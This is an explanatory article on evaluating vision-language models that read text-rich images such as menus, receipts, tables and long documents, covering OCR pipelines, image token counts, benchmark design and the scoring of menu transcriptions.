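# Evaluating vision-language models on text-rich images: menus, tables and long documents

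## How vision-language models read text in images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to pull the total off a photographed receipt, translate a menu, turn a scanned table into a spreadsheet, or answer questions about a sixty-page report. Such images are text-rich, meaning that most of their content is writing. Testing how well VLMs handle them has become a field of its own, partly because a small error, such as one wrong digit in a price, matters more than a small error in a photo caption.

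### What a reader has to do

Answering "How much is the mushroom risotto?" from a menu of eighty dishes requires recognising the characters on the page and recovering the layout. Layout matters because menus often list prices in a separate column, so someone could read every word and number correctly and still not know which price belongs to which dish. The next steps are to find the risotto line and use the information in it. Here that means copying a number, but working out the cost of two risottos and a coffee also requires arithmetic.

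A model can fail at recognition, layout, search or use while succeeding at the other three. The error analysis in *CC-OCR V2* (2026), a benchmark of document tasks, lists 13 types of failure, only some of which come from misreading characters. In one type, the model finds the right field but replaces a character with one of similar shape. In others, it reads the local text correctly but miscounts repeated elements in a chart or fails to combine evidence from several parts of the document.

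*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, includes a manual review of nearly 200 wrong answers from four models. Some models had picked the wrong page or region. Where the location was about right, most errors in extracting the fact came from misreading text, tables or charts, and errors in the final answer came mainly from misinterpretation and bad arithmetic. *DocScope* puts finding the page before reading the fact, whereas a program that transcribes everything first finds the page afterwards. The four steps are best taken as a list of things that can go wrong, and a VLM may not perform them one after another.

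### From pixels to an answer, with and without OCR

Optical character recognition (OCR), the older way to read a page by computer, turns the text in an image into machine-readable characters. A classical OCR pipeline is a chain of separate programs. *MDPBench* (2026) describes the usual order, in which one program detects the layout, others detect and recognise the elements, and the system then merges the pieces and reconstructs the reading order. Rules for cropping and straightening connect the stages. To answer a question about the page, a language model receives the resulting text but not the image.

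A VLM can skip these steps and answer directly from the page image, producing a transcript only if asked. Some systems combine the two designs. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026) describes pipelines that keep the old layout detector but use a single language-model-based recogniser for all recognition, and others that call the same large model twice, once to detect the blocks and once to read the crops.

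In a pipeline, an evaluator can inspect the text that OCR passes to the language model. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, gave five small language models the text of forms and receipts, once as clean text built from human annotations and once as the output of three OCR engines, and held everything else fixed. The best model on clean text lost first place in 10 of 27 comparisons with OCR text. Evaluators can't make that swap inside a VLM, because recognition and reasoning happen in one pass.

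The pipeline loses the page's layout. A form that puts a label on the left and its value far to the right becomes a string of words, without the spacing that linked them. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026), from a team at Baidu, gives an idea of how much this can reduce accuracy. The team passed the output of each of four specialised OCR systems to Qwen3-4B, a small text-only language model, and compared the results with two VLMs of about the same size that worked from the image. On DocVQA, which asks about document pages, the VLMs scored 92.8 and 94.9, and the pipelines scored between 55.9 and 67.1. On CharXiv, which asks about charts in scientific papers, every pipeline scored zero.

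Those gaps probably overstate the advantage of images, because the team was presenting its own VLM and the language model in the pipelines was small. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered the same questions from page images and from OCR text. On public documents of up to 50 pages, accuracy averaged 0.66 with page images and 0.57 with OCR text, a clear lead for images but much smaller than thirty points. On 19 to 25% of questions, exactly one of the two inputs produced a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the text did worse because of OCR errors or because the answers were in figures that a transcript would leave out. *OCR or Not?* (2026) found no significant drop in information extraction for some recent models when they received the image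 without the OCR text.

A VLM that transcribes a whole page in a single pass can run out of output tokens and return nothing usable. *Collapse, Not Complexity* (2026) notes that conventional pipelines largely avoid this failure. VLMs also invent text. In *Structure-Aware Text Recognition for Ancient Greek Critical Editions* (2026), training VLMs on a difficult script did not fully eliminate hallucinations, while classical OCR stayed competitive for plain text recognition and ran on an ordinary processor.

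### How an image becomes visual tokens

Language models work on tokens, which for English text are words or pieces of words. An image must also be converted into tokens, called visual tokens. In all six open models studied in *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder does this conversion, and a language model takes in the visual tokens and writes the answer.

*ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, describes one current encoder, that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The encoder first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers. A stack of transformer layers then lets the patches exchange information. Finally, a small network merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Other models differ mainly in patch size. Qwen2.5-VL used patches of 14 by 14 pixels and the same merging,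 so each token covered 28 by 28 pixels. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens with the smaller patches and 784 with the larger.

An image of a typed A4 page can take nearly four times as many tokens as the words on it. A4 paper measures 8.27 by 11.69 inches, so at 144 dots per inch (dpi) the image is about 1,191 by 1,684 pixels. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, the image takes about 2,560 tokens, while 500 words of typed English take roughly 700. Clavié and Brand (2025) found a similar figure for text in *ReadBench*. When they turned typed text into page images, 8,000 tokens of text filled about 12 A4 pages, or some 670 tokens a page.

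Anthropic's current Claude models count image tokens in nearly the same way. According to the company's *Vision* guide, they use one token per 28-by-28-pixel block, including partly filled blocks, so the page takes up 43 columns and 61 rows, or 2,623 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the image costs about one cent and the typed words about 0.3 cents.

Every provider also limits image size, and this matters more to an evaluator than the price. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens. For older models the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens, and anything larger is shrunk before the model receives it, by default without warning. The token limit is usually the stricter of the two. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dpi, which is 1,075 by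 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568, but the page would take 2,145 tokens, so an older model receives it at 924 by 1,307. An evaluator can set the API to reject oversized images with an error instead, which seems sensible for a reading test.

OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra and multiplies the total by 1.2. The "high" detail setting shrinks an image to fit 2,500 patches. The "original" setting, which OpenAI recommends for OCR, keeps a normal page at its original dimensions.

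According to Google's *Media resolution* guide, Gemini 3 and 4 have a token budget for each item whatever its size in pixels, by default 1,120 tokens for an image and 560 for a PDF page. If the user explicitly sets a PDF's resolution to low, medium or high, Gemini also receives the text stored inside the file. A good score is then weak evidence that the model can read from pixels, so it is safer to send each page as an image.

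### How large the letters are when they arrive

Resolution only matters through its effect on the letters. A typographic point is 1/72 of an inch, so

font size in pixels = points × dpi / 72

Twelve-point type is 12 pixels at 72 dpi, 15.5 pixels at 92.9 dpi (the setting Clavié and Brand used, close to a common computer screen) and 50 pixels at 300 dpi. The font size includes room for tall letters and descenders. In Arial, a capital's height is a bit over 70% of the font size and a lowercase x's is about half, so at 92.9 dpi the x is eight pixels high.

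If the provider shrinks the image, the letters shrink in proportion. Applying the published rules to an A4 page of 12-point type gives these figures:

| Model and setting | Tokens at 144 dpi | Font size received | Tokens at 300 dpi | Font size received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,623 | 24 px | 4,756 | 33 px |
| Older Claude models | 1,551 | 19 px | 1,551 | 19 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,417 | 24 px | about 2,970 | 27 px |
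| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 2,417 | 24 px | 10,296 | 50 px |

Large images are shrunk for older Claude models, so a scan at 300 dpi gains nothing over one at 144. A paper that reports only the dpi of its images omits the size after resizing, which readers need. Photographs have no meaningful dpi, so the letters are measured directly in pixels. For an older Claude model, a menu photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is resized to 1,456 by 819, which reduces lettering 30 pixels high to 11.

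The smallest text a model can read varies by model and has to be measured. Between 72 and 300 pixels per inch, resolution seems to matter little for plain 12-point pages. Clavié and Brand tested that range on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and its scores barely changed. Fine detail is more easily lost. The AllSpark Team gave the Qwen3.8 encoder pairs of fine stripe patterns, identical except that the light and dark bands were swapped. On a scale where 0 means the same and 2 means opposite, the two patterns were 1.42 apart after the patch step but only 0.07 apart in the finished visual tokens.

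The team also placed between 6 and 20 small shapes, each 10 to 12 pixels wide, in a strip ten tokens long. A simple classifier recovered the right count from the visual tokens every time. The language model, working from the same tokens, was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 27% of the time with exactly ten, and never with more. The encoder had preserved the count even when the language model got it wrong, so the result above should not be read as a limit on legibility.

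Enlarging the image spreads a detail over more tokens and sometimes corrects the answer. In one of the team's examples, a model counted three stripes on a shoe that had four, then counted correctly when the whole photograph was made four times larger. Across 29 benchmarks, choosing the enlargement to suit each image raised average accuracy by 0.73 to 2.66 points, depending on the model. The gain is modest for most images, though one would expect more for a menu in small print. OpenAI also advises enlarging small text.

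### Four families of test

Tests of reading fall into four families, which differ in how much of the text the model has to get right.

| Family | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | One image | "How much is the mushroom risotto?" |
| Whole-image transcription | One image | "Write out all the text on this menu, from top to bottom." |
| Page parsing | One page | "Convert this page to Markdown, with tables in HTML and formulas in LaTeX." |
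| Long-document question | Dozens of pages | "In which year covered by this report did the number of branches first fall?" |

A short question tests all four reading steps, but only at one spot on the page. A model can answer it correctly and still be unable to read the other 79 dishes on the menu, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Whole-image transcription tests every character but requires no search and hardly any reasoning. Page parsing also tests layout, because the output has to preserve tables, formulas and reading order, so it needs its own metrics.

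A model's success on one family of text-reading tasks is weak evidence about its performance on the others. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 questions on single images, sorted into 23 tasks that include full-page OCR, table and document parsing, and questions whose answers appear in the image. On the English tasks, GPT-4o scored 71.1 for understanding visual text, 61.2 for text recognition and 36.3 for parsing elements such as tables, charts and formulas. GPT-4o is several generations old, and the tasks use different metrics, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. But scoring differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between answering questions about a page and reproducing its structure.

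Fu and colleagues left out multi-page documents because a long input tests a model's handling of long sequences as well as its reading. Finding the relevant text also matters far more in long documents. MMLongBench-Doc, the public set that Pottanigari and colleagues used, has 1,091 questions on 135 PDFs that average 48 pages. Some answers are on one page, others have to be combined from several, and some questions have no answer in the document, which the model has to recognise. Many systems send the model only the pages that a retrieval program picks as likely to be relevant. A wrong answer may then mean that the VLM never received the right page, so *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) separates encoding the pages, retrieving them and drawing the answer from them, and varies one stage at a time while keeping the others fixed.

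## What general benchmarks ask and how weak reading passes them

A general multimodal benchmark tests many visual abilities, such as counting apples, naming a landmark or judging how two people in a photograph are related, and usually includes reading. MMBench, MME, SEED-Bench and MMMU, four of the best known, all date from 2023. Nearly all their questions are multiple-choice or yes/no, and none of them tests whether a model can transcribe a whole page.

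### How the four are built

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,217 multiple-choice questions divided among 20 abilities, with at least 125 questions each. One ability is OCR, which here covers text, formulas and tables. Another covers charts, code and other structured text. The questions are spread roughly evenly across abilities, so each of these two accounts for about 5% of the total. More than 80% of the images come from the internet, and only 18 images come from TextVQA, an older dataset of questions about text in photographs.

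Guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues devised CircularEval to counter this. The model answers the same question once for each option, with the options shifted by one place each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. With four options, random guessing would earn credit once in 256 attempts. CircularEval lowered GPT-4V's score on the public part of the benchmark by 10.8 points, to 74.3%.

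*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has two yes/no questions for each image, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Each of its 14 subtasks is scored out of 200, by adding the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both answers correct. Random guessing scores about 75. The OCR subtask has 40 of the 2,374 questions, on 20 images that the team deliberately kept simple. The subtasks on arithmetic, code and translation from Chinese also require reading and have 40 questions each.

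Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) produced most of the 19,242 questions in *SEED-Bench* largely automatically. They ran several programs over each photograph to describe it in words, including an OCR program for any text. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then wrote a question and four options from the description, and human annotators checked the result. Only 85 of the questions are about text, and these probably lean towards text that is easy to read, because text that the OCR program missed was unlikely to become a question.

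For *MMMU*, a test of college subjects, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) had about 50 students collect 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. The images are of 30 types, including tables, but there is no separate category for reading. The team also gave text-only language models the output of an OCR program, and their scores hardly improved. The words in the images are therefore rarely enough to answer a question, though they may often be necessary.

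| Benchmark | Questions | Format | Score from guessing | Questions about reading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 3,217 | Two to four options | About 25%, or near zero with CircularEval | About 5% |
| MME | 2,374 | Yes/no | 50% | 1.7%, or 6.7% with arithmetic, code and translation |
| SEED-Bench | 19,242 | Four options | 25% | 0.4% |
| MMMU | 11,550 | 94% multiple-choice | 24% | No separate category |

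### Few reading questions in a large average

A model that got all 85 text questions in SEED-Bench wrong would lose less than half a percentage point from its overall score. Most 2023 models did badly on these questions. Li and colleagues found that every model outside the InstructBLIP family scored below 40%, where guessing gives 25%. The separate text score is also imprecise, because with 85 questions a score of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

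MME gives reading more weight, because each subtask counts equally however few questions it has. OCR is one of ten perception subtasks, so it makes up a tenth of the perception total. A model can still read poorly and rank high. Lion came fourth of 30 models in perception with an OCR score of 72.5 out of 200, slightly below what guessing would earn. GPT-4V had by far the best OCR score, 185, but came tenth. It scored zero at recognising celebrities, probably because it declined to answer. On MMBench, Liu and colleagues found that 74% of the questions GPT-4V refused were about celebrities.

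The same arithmetic applies to MMBench. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, puts GPT-4o at 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 84.4%. If OCR is 5% of the questions, an eight-point gap in OCR alone would account for the difference, and so would an eight-point gap in recognising image styles.

### Help from the options and from general knowledge

Suppose a model can read a fraction *k* of the text items and guesses at the rest. With *n* options, its expected score is

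score = k + (1 − k) / n

A model that can read 40% of the items and guesses at random on the rest scores about 55% on four-option questions and 70% on yes/no questions. CircularEval, which repeats each question with the options rotated and gives credit only if every answer is correct, brings the four-option score back to about 40%.

Options also help a model that can read only part of the text, and CircularEval doesn't correct for this. Suppose a question asks the price of the mushroom risotto, which is £14.50, and offers £8.00, £14.50, £22.50 and £31.00. A model that makes out only the first digit will pick the right price in whatever order the options appear. If it had to write the price down, it might put £14.80. A sample question from SEED-Bench asks for the main warning on a sign and offers "Do not enter", "Dead end road", "Beware of bears" and "Trail closed", so a model can answer it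 by reading one word. *OCRBench* (2023), an early test devoted to text, left out true/false and multiple-choice questions on the grounds that they can't accurately measure whether a model recognises words.

A model can answer some questions from general knowledge alone, even when they aren't multiple choice. *Evaluating Menu OCR and Translation* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a question about the year of the Companies Act as an example of the usual kind of OCR question. The answer is 1956, the year of India's well-known act of that name, so a model might give it without looking at the page.

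Few papers report how many questions can be answered without the image. Li and colleagues gave their generated questions to three text-only language models, and for 5.52% of the questions all three answered correctly. Independent random guessing would produce that result for 1.6%. After the team removed those questions, text-only models scored between 26.8% and 28.5% on the benchmark, close to chance. But the filter models were small ones from 2023, and a current language model would probably answer more of the questions correctly.

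MMBench had a stronger filter. If more than half of a group of leading language models answered a question correctly without the image, a person checked it and removed it if it was unsuitable. Without images, GPT-4 scored 2.9% on the remaining questions. Liu and colleagues also ran their filters on MME and SEED-Bench and found unsuitable questions, but they gave examples rather than a count. None of these figures is specific to questions about text.

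MMMU's questions are partly meant to test knowledge, so a wrong answer is as hard to interpret as a right one. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Misread text would be included in the perception errors.

### One dish or the whole menu

Each short question samples one string from the page. The 65 English menus that Wu and colleagues collected for their menu test, MOTBench, list 1,467 dishes, or about 23 each. Suppose a model reads any given dish and its price correctly 95% of the time. On questions about one dish it scores about 95%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it transcribes all 23 without a mistake is

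0.95²³ ≈ 0.31

So a model that answers 19 out of 20 short questions correctly makes at least one mistake on more than two-thirds of the menus. The figures for other accuracies, and for the eighty-dish menu in the earlier example, are as follows.

| Items read correctly | Error-free menus of 23 items | Error-free menus of 80 items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 31% | 2% |
| 99% | 79% | 45% |
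| 99.8% | 95% | 85% |

Scores between 95% and 99% look similar on a short-question test, but for anyone who wants a clean transcript they are far apart.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. Errors on real menus tend to share a cause, such as glare across a column or an ornamental typeface, so they concentrate on a few menus. In the extreme case, the model reads 95% of menus perfectly and the rest not at all. It still scores 95% on short questions, but it also transcribes 95% of menus without error. In a milder case, the model reads 99% of the items on the 80% of menus that are clear, and 79% of the items on the rest. The average is again 95%, and about 64% of the transcripts are free of errors.

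Errors can also be spread more evenly across menus than they would be by chance. A model that always misreads the line in the smallest print gets 22 of the 23 items right on every menu, or about 96%, but never produces an error-free transcript. The short-question score is nearly the same in all these cases, so an evaluator needs several questions on the same image or a full transcript to distinguish them.

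Reading errors certainly cluster to some extent, because accuracy depends heavily on the kind of image. In *CC-OCR*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had models transcribe whole images from many sources. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the nine models at the time, scored 94.8 on one set of receipts and 63.0 on a set of natural scenes containing text.

Sparse text is not always easy to read. Most models in the *CC-OCR* study did about 15 points worse on natural scenes than on documents, so a few words in a street photograph can be harder than a dense page. The common complaint that the text in general benchmarks is too large and sparse to be difficult is fairer to the particular images they use. MME's are simple by design, and SEED-Bench's come from a collection of captioned web pictures. A warning sign in the middle of a photograph has letters many times taller than those on a menu, which are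 only 11 pixels tall after an older Claude model has resized the image, so a model can read the sign and still find the menu illegible.

### How well a general score predicts reading

No one appears to have published a rank correlation between VLMs' scores on general benchmarks and on text-rich ones. A rough check is possible within one benchmark, MME, because its paper reports every subtask score for all 30 models. The models' rankings on perception and on OCR have a correlation of about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical orders, but the correlation is about −0.4 among the ten models with the highest perception scores.

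Neither figure is precise. The OCR score comes from only 40 questions and makes up a tenth of the perception score, and looking only at the top ten weakens any correlation. The pattern is still plausible, because a general score separates models that can barely see from models that see well, and those groups also differ in reading. But it is little help in judging which of several good models reads best, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

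Only a few old models can be compared across benchmarks. Qwen-VL-Chat, CogVLM-Chat and Yi-VL-6B scored 60.9%, 63.6% and 65.5% on MMBench. Their order reversed on the English tasks of OCRBench v2, which all involve text, where they scored 25.7, 19.9 and 19.7. Three weak models are too few to support a general conclusion, but their scores show that the order can change between benchmarks.

General benchmarks still cover abilities that a text-rich test leaves out, and someone choosing a model for photographs as well as invoices needs both. They are also easy to score. MME's questions take a yes or no answer, and SEED-Bench compares the likelihood the model assigns to each option, so neither needs a person or a second model to judge the answer. MMBench uses GPT-4 only to match free-form answers to an option, and in a sample of the hardest cases GPT-4 agreed with people 91.5% of the time. Results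 are easy to compare because every model gets the same questions in the same form.

A benchmark's breakdown by ability is often more useful than its total. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* argues that MMBench's separate scores can reveal trade-offs that a single number would conceal. For text, the separate scores revealed problems that the totals would have hidden. Liu and colleagues listed tables, diagrams and layouts among three weaknesses common to all the VLMs they tested, and found that commercial models were well ahead of open ones in that area. Li and colleagues also noticed poor text recognition.

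### Tests made only of text

DocVQA, a set of questions about document pages, has been available since at least 2021. Its questions aren't multiple choice, but it is nearly too easy to be useful for comparing models. According to the OCRBench v2 paper, Qwen2.5-VL had reached 96.4% by early 2025, against 98.1% for people. The images have also been public for years, so high scores may come partly from memory, which evaluators can test by editing the images.

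*OCRBench* widened the range with 1,000 questions on five kinds of text task. Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.8% on it, which also leaves little room for improvement. Fu and colleagues add that some questions in the older text datasets can be answered without the image, though they give no number. High scores on these tests didn't mean that reading was solved. *MME-Survey* (2024) noted that many models still struggled with fine detail, handwriting, meaningless strings and languages other than the main ones.

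Yang and colleagues objected that *OCRBench* tests single lines of text. Their benchmark, CC-OCR, has 7,058 images in 39 subsets and four tracks: text in many settings, multilingual text, document parsing and the extraction of named fields. In late 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.3 on text in many settings, 79.0 on multilingual text and 62.4 on parsing. Yang and most of the team work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Gemini ranked first overall on their benchmark and Qwen second. The 13 failure types mentioned earlier come from the 2026 version, *CC-OCR V2*.

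In *MMDocBench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticised general benchmarks for asking few questions about fine detail and mixing them with the rest, so they can't be scored separately. Their test has 4,338 questions on 2,400 document images, sorted into 15 tasks. For each answer, the model must also give the coordinates of the part of the page that supports it. A model that answers a question about the year of the Companies Act from memory can't easily pass that check. Almost all 16 models had trouble with the coordinates, including those that answered well. Some tasks have few questions, however. Logical reasoning has 32, only one of them about a financial report.

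TIU-Bench (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 22,000 questions in 18 subtasks and more than 100,000 annotations of complete images. The annotations record the text, its position and how the pieces relate, so an evaluator can check a model's account of the whole image as well as its answer. The team also proposed a method in which a model first writes out this structure and then answers from it.

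### Averages over text tasks

A benchmark made up only of text-reading tasks still has a misleading average if the tasks differ enough. OCRBench v2 groups its 23 tasks into eight abilities. Fu and colleagues also rank models on 1,500 images they haven't released, in case the models saw the public questions in training. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was third in English with an average of 63.4. It scored 93.9 for extracting information, such as the fields of a form, and 27.1 for parsing.

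Different metrics probably explain part of that gap, as with GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark, but the pattern holds for almost every leading model. Extraction scores are mostly around 90 and no longer distinguish these models, while all 22 models in the English ranking score below 41 on parsing.

Differences in the average therefore come largely from other abilities, two of which concern location. Spotting requires a model to give both the text and its coordinates, and referring requires it to find where a given piece of text is. The last column below averages the six remaining abilities.

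| Model, English tasks | Average of eight | Extraction | Parsing | Spotting | Average without location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 63.4 | 93.9 | 27.1 | 80.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 90.1 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5 | 90.3 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.4 | 92.0 | 25.3 | 7.4 | 59.4 |
| dots.mocr | 43.3 | 85.0 | 40.3 | 8.7 | 53.2 |

Without the location tasks, GPT-5 moves from eight points behind Gemini to eight points ahead, and Claude Opus 4.6 makes up nearly all of a 15-point deficit. The last column is probably the better guide for someone who wants menus transcribed or questions answered, but location matters a great deal to someone who needs to highlight the source of each answer on the page.

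Low spotting scores may reflect a mismatch in coordinate format rather than an inability to locate text. OCRBench v2 specifies coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but some models use another format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 1.2 for spotting on the public English questions with the standard prompt, and 51.6 on public data with a prompt in its own coordinate format. A similar mismatch could explain some of the poor coordinates that Zhu and colleagues saw on MMDocBench.

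The March 2026 ranking doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the order of the current leading models on these tasks is unknown. Choosing by average score was risky even among the models it does include. Someone converting scanned pages would have passed over dots.mocr, a small open model that tied for nineteenth place but beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview at parsing by 13 points.

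## Testing whether a model can transcribe a whole menu

MOTBench, the menu test by Wu and colleagues, checks every dish on the page. It dates from April 2025 and the models in its rankings are now old, but it is still worth describing in full because its scoring rules are simple and the team checked them against human graders.

### The menus and the task

The set contains 65 English menus with 1,467 dishes and 65 Chinese menus with 2,328 dishes. The Chinese menus are denser, averaging about 36 dishes each. Annotators recorded each dish with its price and the unit it is sold in, such as a portion or a bottle.

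Wu and colleagues sorted the images into four types: simple layouts, menus that mix text with pictures, irregular fonts, and photographs of real scenes. Of the Chinese dishes, 751 are on simple menus, 701 on menus with pictures, 674 in real scenes and only 202 on menus with irregular fonts. The irregular-font score probably comes from only a handful of stylised menus, which makes it imprecise.

Each model had to write out every dish with its price and unit, and translate every dish from English to Chinese or the reverse.

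A prompt of this kind has to define what counts as an item and what counts as its price. For receipts, *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents* (2025) used a prompt that told Gemini 1.5 Pro to give the price of the whole quantity instead of the unit price, and to leave out items with no price or a price of zero. Without the first instruction, a line for two beers at 4.50 each could correctly yield either 4.50 or 9.00. Menus raise similar questions, such as how to record a soup in two sizes, a steak at "market price" or a side that costs extra. If the annotators and the prompt handle these differently, a model can lose points even when it reads the menu correctly.

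### How the scoring works

MOTBench scores transcripts with a short program that searches for strings. It does the following:

1. Take the next dish in the human annotation, with its price and unit.
2. Search the model's whole output for the dish name. If the name is there, add one to the count of names found.
3. If the output contains the price and unit as well, add one to the count of full items found.
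4. After the last dish, divide both counts by the total number of dishes.

The two results are called acc1 and acc2:

acc1 = dishes whose name appears in the output / all dishes

acc2 = dishes whose name, price and unit appear in the output / all dishes

The totals pool all the menus in a language, so a menu with 80 dishes has four times the weight of a menu with 20.

The two scores can be far apart. Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, found 85.6% of the English dish names but only 31.4% of the full items. For nearly two-thirds of the dishes it named, its output lacked the right price or unit.

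The menu's language affected the results as much as the choice of score did. GPT-4o found 94.1% of the English names and 53.0% of the Chinese ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash found about 95% of both. Testing only English menus would have made the two models look about equal.

The longer Chinese menus may partly explain GPT-4o's drop, but the script itself is a likely cause. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues rendered text in more than 100 writing systems for *GlotOCR Bench* and found that most models read fewer than ten of them well, and even the best read fewer than thirty. An evaluator therefore needs a separate score for each script that users will photograph.

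The Chinese results for some of the early-2025 models are below. The last column is acc2 divided by acc1, the share of correctly named dishes that also had the right price and unit.

| Model, Chinese menus | Names found (acc1) | Full items found (acc2) | Named dishes with price and unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.0% | 2.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 44.1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0% | 63.1% | 91% |
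| GPT-4.5 | 70.4% | 59.5% | 84% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 75.5% | 62.0% | 82% |
| Qwen-VL-Max (January 2025) | 81.2% | 71.6% | 88% |
| Moonshot-V1-8K | 84.5% | 59.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.3% | 84.8% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9% | 89.2% | 93% |

Moonshot-V1-8K found far more names than the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B but scored lower on full items. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best acc2 on English menus, at 86.2%. The results table reports this correctly, but the paper's text mistakenly attributes the figure to GPT-4.5.

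Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.5 had more trouble with Chinese menus in irregular fonts than with photographs of real scenes. Gemini found 98.4% of the names in real scenes, 97.6% in simple layouts and 91.1% in irregular fonts, while GPT-4.5 found 76.3% in real scenes and 45.5% in irregular fonts. The InternVL models did better on irregular fonts than on simple layouts, so the hardest type of image depends on the model, at least in this small sample.

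Even a model with the best of these scores, 89% per item, would almost never transcribe a 36-dish menu without a mistake if its errors were independent, for the same reason as in the earlier calculation with 23 items.

### What a string search gets wrong

MOTBench doesn't penalise a model for adding text that isn't on the menu. If a menu has 20 dishes and the model lists those 20 and 30 it made up, both scores are 100%. This matters for VLMs in particular because they invent text, and a made-up dish with a plausible name and price is hard for a customer to spot.

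Short strings cause a related problem because they can appear inside longer ones. A search for "Rice" succeeds if the output contains "Rice pudding", and a search for a price of 8 succeeds if any dish costs 18. A price that the model attached to the wrong dish would probably pass too, because the search covers the whole output and not just the line for that dish.

A search for exact strings can also be too strict. The paper gives no rule for normalising prices, meaning rewriting them in one standard form before comparing them. If the annotation has "14.50" and the model writes "14.5", the search fails. It also fails if the model writes "&" for "and" or breaks a dish name over two lines. In Chinese text, mismatches can also come from symbols that have both full-width and half-width forms, or from spaces between characters. Yang and colleagues converted the symbols to half-width and removed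 the spaces when they prepared CC-OCR.

Other teams publish their rules. In *ExtractBench*, a test of pulling records out of business documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) convert dates to one format and collapse extra spaces. They then require exact equality, with no tolerance for numbers, apart from a few listed exceptions. A menu test could use the same rules, and also drop currency symbols and treat 14.5 and 14.50 as equal. The currency symbol should still be checked separately, because dropping it would hide errors like one in a training sample from *On Efficient Language and Vision Assistants for Visually-Situated Natural Language Understanding* (2024). In that sample, a receipt in Indonesian is turned into a list of menu items with a dollar sign before every price, although the transcript of the receipt has none.

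### Rules, people and language models as graders

Loose and strict errors could cancel out or ruin the scores, and having people grade the same transcripts shows which happens. Wu and colleagues did this with the output of one model, MiniCPM-V 2.6 8B. They also had a language model grade it, a method usually called an LLM judge, and compared both the scores and the LLM judge's grades with the human grades.

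| Agreement with human graders | String search | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| English names (acc1) | 99.25% | 93.52% |
| English full items (acc2) | 99.11% | 95.09% |
| Chinese names (acc1) | 99.79% | 86.94% |
| Chinese full items (acc2) | 99.40% | 95.96% |

The string search was clearly the better grader. It also agreed with people on full items, so price formats can't have caused much trouble for this model. The judge misgraded 13% of Chinese names, which makes it too inaccurate to rank models six points apart, such as InternVL2.5-8B-MPO and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Language models are good at recognizing when two strings mean nearly the same thing, so the judge may have accepted transcripts that had a wrong character.

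The check has two limits. MiniCPM-V 2.6 found only 57% of the Chinese names, and a stronger model may make subtler mistakes or format its answers differently. More seriously, the human graders, like the program, judged only whether each dish on the menu appears in the output. Neither counted invented dishes, so the 99% agreement gives no information about them.

Most recent tests of reading also rely mainly on rules. Zhang and colleagues use no judge, and neither does Roboflow's *OCR Benchmark*, a public ranking by a company that sells computer-vision software. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses both rules and a judge. Its benchmark, ReceiptBench, contains 10,656 photographed or scanned receipts and similar documents. For fields such as the seller's name, a program first looks for an exact match, ignoring case and spacing. If that fails, a small language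 model, Qwen3-4B, decides whether the two names refer to the same thing, so that "Co." can match "Company".

Using the judge only for items that exact matching can't settle limits the effect of the judge's errors. If exact matching settles 90% of the items and the judge gets one in ten of the rest wrong, only 1% of the verdicts are wrong. But the judge needs different instructions for a menu. If the menu says "aubergine" and the model writes "eggplant", a lenient judge would accept it because both words name the same vegetable, even though it is a transcription error.

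### Scoring the list in both directions

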